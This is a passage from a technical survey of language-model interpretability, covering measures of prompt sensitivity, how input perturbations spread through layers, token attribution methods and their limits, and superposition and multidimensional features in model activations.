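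A model can be biased towards insensitive functions and still have scores that swing with a punctuation mark, because average sensitivity counts how many positions matter and can be low even if one position matters a great deal. For example, a function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, yet its result depends entirely on that bit. A model can likewise disregard most of a prompt and still react strongly to the separator. Users need sensitivity to "not" without sensitivity to an extra space, and neither a low average sensitivity nor a small Lipschitz constant would guarantee that.

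### What a bound on the hidden state can predict

Liu and Chu tried to explain prompt sensitivity with an inequality. They apply the first-order formula to the log probability of one chosen token, usually the correct answer, and to the internal state h at a given layer. Then they replace the sum by a product of lengths:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖.

This inequality uses only the sizes and ignores the direction. In the three-entry example above, the bound is 0.25 for the change that shifts the margin by 0.2, and 0.29 for the change that has no effect. The inequality also ignores the higher-order terms of the expansion, so for a large Δh the true change can exceed the bound.

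In all the models, the bound rose with depth. For Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70, while the gradient shrank more slowly. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly move images of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which makes it hard to get equal outputs. However, they scaled the classifier's vectors to a common length before measuring and appear not to have done so for the language models. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its vectors tend to get longer, and distances can grow for that reason alone. Also, a high bound allows a large change but doesn't cause one.

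They then replaced the model's state partway through the layers on one prompt with its state from an equivalent prompt, and compared the resulting output with the second prompt's output. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The drop to 0.73 reduces the gap in probability from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. They present this as proof that differences in the state cause the sensitivity, but that was hardly in doubt, since the model has no other route from input to output. The remaining gap is more informative. They seem to have replaced the state only at the last position, so later attention layers could bring the difference back from earlier positions.

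The bound has had only a coarse test as a predictor. Within a model family, models with a higher average bound tended to switch more often between right and wrong answers when the template changed. But each family contributed only two or three models, and the comparison doesn't test whether the bound predicts which questions' answers will flip. Some of the measured differences may come from how the templates end rather than from the answers. Several of Liu and Chu's 12 templates end in "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a bare letter is a less natural next token. This may also be why the template explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did in nearly all the models.

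### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, start from the other end of the network. Their Token Constraint Bound concerns the final state h, which the model multiplies by the output matrix to get the logits. It estimates how far h can move in any direction before the probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε:

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is that token's row in the output matrix, and μ is the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The square root is the overall size of the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to h. The estimate is again first-order. It also leaves out everything before the final state, so it doesn't measure how far a particular typo would move h.

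δ limits the change in the whole list of probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that the chosen token will stay the same, as its name suggests. If the output rows of two candidates lie a distance D apart, the shortest move that closes a lead of 0.1 is exactly 0.1/D, because the margin depends linearly on h. With ε = 1, the value that Liu and colleagues use, δ is 2.8/D, which is 28 times as far. They point out that only comparisons between values of δ matter, but these can understate how much the shortest move differs. For a lead of 2, the shortest move is 2/D, 20 times as far as before, whereas δ rises only about 2.4 times, to 6.7/D.

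With more than two candidates, δ can even rank predictions in the wrong order of stability. On 309 varied prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between δ and the logit margin was −0.40, so predictions with a *smaller* lead tended to count as more stable. This follows from the definition of δ. If a hundred tokens have about 1 per cent each, none of their probabilities can change much in absolute terms, but a different token can easily take the top place. δ rose with the margin only on 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, where the correlation was 0.62. The margin divided by the distance between the two output rows is a simpler way to predict flips under greedy decoding, and it is exact for the final state.

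Liu and colleagues report that revising prompts to raise both accuracy and δ increased worst-case accuracy under small prompt changes from 0.25 to 0.65. It was 0.40 when they instead selected prompts by the probability of the right answer. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a clearer prompt could improve accuracy, δ and robustness together. The experiment doesn't test whether a low δ on a particular prompt means that a small change will flip its answer.

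One of their examples shows how a stable prediction can follow from a very unstable one. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and makes $60 from 12 trees, and the model must find the average number of branches per tree. It got the answer, 20, every time. When the researchers added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, it got the answer wrong every time, and δ rose from 8 to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, δ was about 49,000, and the answer was still wrong. They typically measured δ just before the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the reasoning had presumably settled the answer, so the sensitive point was earlier in the text.

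### How changes spread through the layers

Direct measurements show that models respond differently to a disturbance. Labiosa and colleagues gave five models clean and corrupted versions of the same questions, averaged the states over all positions, and compared their directions layer by layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference was largest in the early layers, and between 21 and 60 per cent of it had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, and almost none of it disappeared. Replacing words with homophones was an exception. Because this measure ignores vector length, it is better evidence of growth than Liu and Chu's distances. The results suggest that pushing similar prompts apart is common but not universal.

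The difference grew more across the layers in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights, the difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 times that in the shallowest third, respectively.

However, larger growth inside the network did not lead to more wrong answers. On three further kinds of typing error, the difference at the last layer was four to five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still answered correctly 87 to 90 per cent of the questions it had got right on clean text, compared with only 60 to 72 per cent for Phi-3.5. Within Phi-3.5, questions that the model got wrong because of the typing errors showed larger differences than those it still got right, but only in the later layers, and the two groups were typically about half a standard deviation apart. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly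 chosen question from the first group has a larger difference than one from the second about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Chan and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared six kinds of edit in GPT-2. The table shows their results when the edits affected 30 per cent of the characters, words or tokens.

| Type of edit | Share of the generated text that changed | Negative log-likelihood (3.9 on clean text) |
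|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard slips | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters changed the model's continuation the most, but random tokens did the most damage to its predictions. Random characters and keyboard slips made the model's internal states least similar overall to the clean states, while shuffling left them fairly similar. Random tokens caused the largest increase in the number of dimensions the states seemed to occupy.

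Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. Changing 30 per cent of characters leaves a five-letter word intact only 17 per cent of the time, so it is a much heavier edit than changing 30 per cent of words. Character edits also change the number of tokens, so the internal comparison pairs positions that no longer correspond, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The negative log-likelihood apparently includes the inserted tokens, which are hard to predict regardless of their effect on neighbouring tokens. Even so, random tokens and random words changed the output almost equally but differed clearly in the other measure, so a tester who looks only at the generated text would miss the difference.

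They also looked for the parts of GPT-2 that pass on the effect of a corrupted input. After corrupting the input, they restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. The heads that helped most when restored tended to be those whose weights raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. The effect of a wrong token may spread partly because these heads copy the token forward, but they may also just have more influence in general.

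Some networks can also tolerate changes much larger than a typo. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones while the models were running. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the first and last layers did the most harm, and changing the middle layers did much less. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study removing weights from trained models, report that small disturbances grow in every layer, while disturbances as large as those from removing weights are partly absorbed. If the same is true of edits to the input, a gradient would be a misleading guide to how the effect of swapping a whole token grows or shrinks through the network, because a gradient describes only very small changes.

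## Can we tell which input tokens a model relied on?

People who debug a language model often want to know which words in the prompt led to an answer. *Attribution* methods score each input token by its contribution to one output, such as the logit of the chosen token. They can also score neurons. Different methods can disagree even on a very simple input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the review "The service was terrible and the food was awful". Given this review, a hypothetical model outputs f = 1, meaning "negative", if the text contains "terrible", "awful" or both, and f = 0 otherwise.

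### Four ways to score a token

The simplest method is to delete a token and record how far the output falls. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "terrible" or "awful", and one review contains both. Deleting either word leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and both words score zero, although the model relied only on them. In a real language model, deleting a token also shifts every later token by one position. Testers therefore often replace the token with a placeholder, but a placeholder in the middle of a sentence is also an unusual input.

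The gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes, fails here in the same way. Let a and b be the strengths of "terrible" and "awful", from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let f = a + b − ab, which agrees with the rule whenever each clue is fully present or absent. The rate of change of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when "awful" is fully present, so "terrible" again scores zero.

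Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, which stands for missing input, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In a language model, i indexes the entries of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. In the review, both strengths equal α along the path, so the gradient for each clue is 1 − α. This averages ½ over the path, so each clue scores ½. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), which is 1 here, because they divide the total change in f along the path among the inputs. This property is called *completeness*.

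Shapley values come from game theory. The tester adds the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when a given token is added. With two clues there are two orders. The first clue added raises f from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each scores (1 + 0)/2 = ½. Shapley values are also complete, but computing them exactly requires the output for every subset of the tokens. For 20 tokens that is over a million runs, so programs such as SHAP approximate them.

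Half each seems fairer than zero. But suppose a second model calls a review negative only if it contains *both* words (f = ab).

| Method | Either clue is enough | Both clues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit sensibly in both cases, but a user who sees only that each word received half the credit can't tell whether removing one would change the answer. Deletion scores show whether it would, but they divide the credit incorrectly. A tester who computes both kinds of score can tell the two models apart.

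### Heat maps that ignore the model

Much of the early evidence about these methods comes from image classifiers, where an explanation is usually a heat map of the important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels.

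Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. The plain gradient passed both tests.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. However, the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original almost immediately. The outline survived partly because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, so the shape of the input remains visible even if the gradient is meaningless.

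Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison, and describes tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well under modified tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that on images, all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is reliable, since a score can depend on the weights and still be misleading. A plausible picture is still weak evidence of what the model relied on. Coloured words in a prompt probably carry the same risk, because a reader expects "terrible" to matter whether or not the model used it.

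### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should not be read as scores of how much each token mattered, even though they are positive and add up to one. For each input to a trained text classifier, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output nearly unchanged. They found such weights for many inputs. They reasoned that if two very different sets of weights give nearly the same output, there is no reason to prefer either set as the explanation.

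For example, if two positions have the same value vector, an attention head that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same output as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new weights separately for every input, so a single trained model might never produce them all. They proposed the harder test of training a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

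The harder test didn't settle the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used such adversaries on classification tasks, but could not get them to produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a second model has little freedom to find another solution if it must also copy the first one's mistakes. We also can't tell whether different attention is a genuine alternative or an artificial trick without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

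Attention is harder to read as a token score in today's models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, each with its own attention weights. Earlier layers also mix information between positions, so a head that attends to "play" may receive information about "services".

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a model has a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Compare f(x) = x with g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions are 1 higher at the actual input than at the baseline, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f is increasing and g is decreasing, so someone who concludes from the positive score that a larger x would raise the output is wrong about g.

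*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. For any score and any behaviour near the actual input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with that score and that behaviour. A user who relies only on the scores to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. If the guaranteed success rate is 80 per cent for one kind, it is at most 20 per cent for the other.

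This is a worst-case result and might not apply to trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the experiments involved a language model.

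Despite the theorems, a complete score still correctly divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the input tokens. But it is a mistake to use the score to predict what a change to the input would do. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but swapping a token is rarely a small enough change.

Running the model repeatedly can also show whether its output depends on an input. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Tokens make this easier in one respect, since someone testing a particular replacement can run the model on both prompts.

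*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that linear scores for individual inputs can't represent even very simple functions where only one group of inputs is correlated, but scores for groups can. The difficulty with "terrible" and "awful" is an example of this more general problem.

### Comparing many answers instead of two

Methods for measuring token importance are also hard to apply to current chatbots. Computing gradients or reading attention weights requires the model's weights, which companies don't release for closed models. Shapley values can be computed from outputs alone, but they divide a single number among the input tokens, and a chatbot's output is text. A tester could use the log probability of one fixed answer as that number, but this ignores other answers with the same meaning. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) say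 they know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

Their own method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), needs only the ability to sample answers. It replaces one word of the prompt with a close synonym and collects a batch of answers to each version (40 in their sample code). An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. DBSA then computes the *energy distance* between the two batches:

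E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B the average distance among the original answers, and C the average among the new ones. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the distance between them is 1. If the synonym has no effect, A, B and C are all 0.5 and E is zero, but a tester who compared only one answer from each prompt would still see a difference half the time. If the synonym makes the model always give the first answer, C falls to zero and E rises to 0.5.

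With a limited number of answers, E is rarely exactly zero even if nothing has changed. DBSA therefore pools the answers, splits them at random into two new batches, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these splits with an energy distance at least as large as that between the original batches. DBSA repeats the whole test for several synonyms of each word and averages both the distances and the p-values. With three synonyms per word and 40 answers each, a 60-word prompt requires 40 + 60 × 3 × 40 = 7,240 answers.

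In a clinical example about a man with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence that the model is stable than Rauba and colleagues take it to be. Forty answers may be too few to detect a small effect, and averaging p-values can hide a large effect. For example, p-values of 0.01 and 0.59 average 0.30. Their coloured displays can also make a word look influential when it isn't, because they scale the scores within each prompt, so some word is always the darkest even if all the differences are noise.

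The paper also compares the word rankings of seven models on this prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which the paper presents as relatively similar, was only 0.14. Either the models depend on different words or the rankings are largely noise. Running the method twice on the same model would help show which.

A low DBSA score has a narrower meaning than a low deletion score. If "swollen" can replace "oedematous" without effect, the wording doesn't matter, but the symptom may still matter a great deal. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the change to the word, but their algorithm leaves out the division. A word without close synonyms can therefore seem more important than it is, because its replacements are larger changes. DBSA also changes only one word at a time, so, like deletion,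 it can give two clues low scores when either one is enough.

### Effects of several words together

Qin and colleagues address this blind spot by scoring combinations of words. For two words, the *interaction* is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members:

I(a, b) = f(a and b) − f(a alone) − f(b alone) + f(neither)

If either "terrible" or "awful" is enough, each word alone has an effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are necessary, the single effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. Interactions for larger groups are calculated with the same alternating signs. The number of words in a group is the *order* of the interaction. Qin and colleagues also allow "or" interactions, which count if any word in the group is present, so one "or" interaction of 1 can describe the case where either word is enough.

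They applied this to 50 open models with multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU, taking the log odds of the correct answer as the model's output. For each question, they masked every possible subset of its words and compared the interactions under five templates that differed only in capitals and punctuation. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

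The sensitivity score divides the change in each sizeable interaction between the two templates by its average size under them, then averages the results. It runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (every interaction vanishes or reverses its sign). The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even 1.27 is high, equivalent to every interaction changing by a factor of about 4.5. Most of the larger interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

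Low-order interactions (up to a third of the words) were the most stable, and high-order interactions (more than two thirds) were the least stable. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples had lower scores, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable.

Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern, however. An interaction of order k combines 2ᵏ outputs. If a new template shifted each output by an independent random amount, the typical shift in the interaction would be √(2ᵏ) times as large, or 2 times for a pair and 32 times for ten words. High-order interactions could therefore look less stable than low-order ones even if the model were equally stable on every masked prompt.

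The comparison also covered mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. The table shows the four pairs of models that Qin and colleagues matched by the number of weights active for each token. Higher scores mean less stable interactions.

| Mixture-of-experts model (active weights) | Dense model (weights) | ARC scores | MMLU scores |
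|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat (2.7 billion) | Qwen2.5-3B instruct (3 billion) | 1.67 and 1.61 | 1.64 and 1.63 |
| OLMoE base (1 billion) | OLMo-1B base (1 billion) | 1.71 and 1.63 | 1.72 and 1.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base (3 billion) | Qwen3-4B base (4 billion) | 1.64 and 1.57 | 1.68 and 1.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B instruct (3 billion) | Qwen3-4B instruct (4 billion) | 1.58 and 1.48 | 1.62 and 1.55 |

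The dense model was more stable in each of these pairs, but usually by less than 0.1, and in three pairs it also had slightly more active weights. The first pair compares different generations of Qwen. The Mistral family is an exception. On ARC, the mixture-of-experts base model Mixtral scored 1.70 and the dense Mistral-7B scored 1.75, perhaps because Mixtral has 13 billion active weights and Mistral-7B has 7 billion. Qin and colleagues suggest that a changed template sends tokens to different experts, which is plausible, but their scores don't test it.

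Measuring the interactions between words in a 13-word question requires 2¹³ = 8,192 masked prompts, and each further word doubles the number. For longer prompts, Qin and colleagues score only selected words and phrases and leave the rest unmasked.

They also call interactions the model's "internal logic" because the interactions add up exactly to the output for every masked prompt. But this is true of any function, since the formula only rewrites 2ⁿ outputs as 2ⁿ interactions. Their better evidence is that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions nearly reproduce all the outputs. Even this only describes how the outputs depend on the words, and many different computations could produce the same dependence.

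### What a token score can support

A sound claim about a token includes the input, the replacement and the output measured. Hardy's comparison of Khanmigo's plans for Black and White children, for example, is good evidence of how those two words affect the plans for that form. It doesn't show what the assistant would write if the form left out the child's race, or how those words would affect its response to a form about another subject.

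Deletion scores, Shapley values, DBSA scores and interactions don't show how a model arrived at its outputs. They depend only on what the model outputs for various prompts, so two models with the same outputs get the same scores even if they compute those outputs differently. Rotating the residual stream as Elhage and colleagues describe would change nearly every number in it but none of these scores.

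## Why do activations not line up with concepts?

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out how it arrives at its outputs. The simplest approach is to work out what each activation represents on its own, but this often fails. The usual explanation is superposition, but there are several others, and fixing one problem may not fix the rest. The evidence ranges from experiments on Llama to thought experiments about chess programs.

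### Arbitrary and preferred axes

Whether a feature stored as a direction has an entry of its own depends on the choice of axes. The example pattern for French, (2, −1, 2), has length 3, so rotating the axes can turn it into (3, 0, 0), where a single entry holds the feature.

In the residual stream, no set of axes is better than another, because every block reads and writes the stream through matrices that can be adjusted to cancel a rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as another example. Researchers find a direction for gender by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", since there is no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to represent gender.

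The neurons of an MLP layer are different, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation changes the result, so these axes matter. Llama's function is smoother than ReLU, but it also acts on each neuron separately.

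A network that gives a feature its own neuron can apply a threshold to that feature without disturbing the others. This creates some pressure during training to line features up with neurons, but no such pressure in the residual stream. The difference follows from the design of the transformer, so it applies to real models too. However, a feature can still be spread over many neurons, and training may favour certain entries of the stream for other reasons. For example, common training methods scale the update of each weight separately.

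### More features than dimensions

Even with the best choice of axes, a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Language models probably represent far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models represent more minor public figures than they have neurons.

High-dimensional spaces offer a way around the limit because the number of directions that fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/64, or 0.016. If a network stores each feature along one of these directions, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. With 50 others active at full strength, this noise is typically about √50/64 = 0.11, which a threshold can filter out. With 1,000 others,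 it is about 0.49, and the reading is nearly useless. This works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely active. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store features this way.

To test whether training finds such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose features they knew because they had invented them. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise lies randomly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to recover it:

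- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The second step estimates each feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction, adding a constant from b, and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers declared important.

Without the ReLU, the best such network stores the m most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, what the network stores depends on how sparse the features are. When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

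The best arrangement of three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane is a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows what the network reads if the features have a strength of 1 and b is zero.

| Active features | State h | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
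| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its own reading is 1 and the others' readings are −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5.

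The second coordinate of h rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3 and does not depend on feature 1. On its own, a value of zero could mean that no feature is active, that only feature 1 is, or that features 2 and 3 cancel each other out. The coordinate looks polysemantic even though each feature has a definite direction.

A simplified calculation shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The triangle's squared error is 0 with at most one active feature, 0.5 with two and 3 with all three, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the model instead stores two features at right angles and always predicts p for the third, the average error is p − p². The triangle has the smaller error when p is below one third. Its error is about 65 times smaller at p = 0.01, but more than twice the alternative's at p = 0.5.

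In small networks the switch between arrangements can be abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from dropping one feature to storing both, as +1 and −1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied networks with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on average. In narrow networks, some features had a direction of substantial length and the others had almost none. As the networks became wider, the share of features with a direction rose smoothly to 100 per cent. The width needed to reach 100 per cent grew roughly in proportion to E × log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active. This smooth rise is compatible with the abrupt switch in small networks, since each feature can be either stored or dropped while the number stored grows smoothly. Even the narrow networks stored more features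 than they had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to h, which gave it preferred axes. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 5 to 8 per cent of the time, the network represented eight features with the five neurons, and all five became polysemantic. Sparsity can evidently outweigh the incentive to give each neuron only one feature.

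Superposition might also help explain why some small input changes have large effects. If each reading of a feature also picks up a little of many others, an attacker can shift that reading by slightly changing many inputs that should be irrelevant. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to extend this to real networks, because other theories explain the same attacks without superposition.

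The evidence that real language models use superposition is also indirect. These models contain polysemantic neurons, sometimes in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning, and toy models produce the same mixture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that superposition can be measured exactly only in toy models, because the measurement requires knowing the true features, and nobody has a list of those for Llama. Guo and colleagues call superposition a leading account, which seems fair, although some researchers began to challenge it in 2026.

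### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons even if it has plenty of room. Suppose that two neurons hold a + b and a − b instead of a and b. Both respond to both features. Such an arrangement can even be useful. An MLP without gating has no direct way to multiply two numbers, but it can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with several neurons. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. A researcher who varied x and then y would find neurons that respond to both. One could equally say that x + y is the real feature and that the researcher was looking for the wrong one. This explanation is less convincing for neurons whose meanings have nothing to do with each other.

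Sometimes the researcher may not know the concept. For example, a direction might track the entropy of a gas, which physicists use as a measure of disorder. Entropy rises when the gas gets warmer and also when two different gases mix, so the direction would seem to have two unrelated meanings to someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

A network could also use a non-linear code. Elhage and colleagues describe one that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into a single number t. The first decimal digit of t stores x rounded down to one decimal place, and the remaining digits store y. For x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. Neither feature is represented by a direction, and a small change in t can greatly change the decoded values. If t rises from 0.399 to 0.401, x goes from 0.3 to 0.4, but y falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks rely on such codes much,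 because the codes are hard to learn and a network would have to decode them before using the values.

Finally, a network might combine neurons like the digits of a binary number. Four neurons that are either on or off can label 16 facts, and each neuron is on for eight facts that may be unrelated. Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition of a feature. There are 16 features in four dimensions if each fact counts as a feature, but only four features if each digit does.

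These arguments show what networks could do, not that any particular neuron in a language model became polysemantic this way. The difference between simple mixing and superposition still matters in practice. A change of axes is enough to separate a and b in the first example, but under superposition no change of axes can give every feature its own axis. This is why researchers train sparse autoencoders to look for a longer list of overlapping directions. A method that separates a few mixed features may therefore still fail under superposition.

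### Features with more than one dimension

The features described so far are single quantities that can be larger or smaller. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature for a place's location, for example, might be reducible because it might split into independent features for latitude and longitude.

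Their best-known example is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at about (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so both coordinates are needed to identify the day. Moving forward two days means rotating about 103 degrees around the circle.

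To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the state at the weekday token to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of that state with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new day's answer almost as much as copying in the entire state from a prompt about that day. This is good evidence that the plane containing the circle holds most of the information about the day that the models need.

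It is weaker evidence that the model calculates by turning around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026), who report that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. Its own experiments look at the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as though the circle were a continuous clock.

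Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When the researchers pushed the state halfway towards the next day, the model's predicted time for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

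They also searched almost 50,000 web page excerpts ending in a weekday for text that would fill the gaps. After they subtracted the part of the state that depended only on the preceding text, seven separate clusters remained. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the state towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, so it didn't fill the gaps either.

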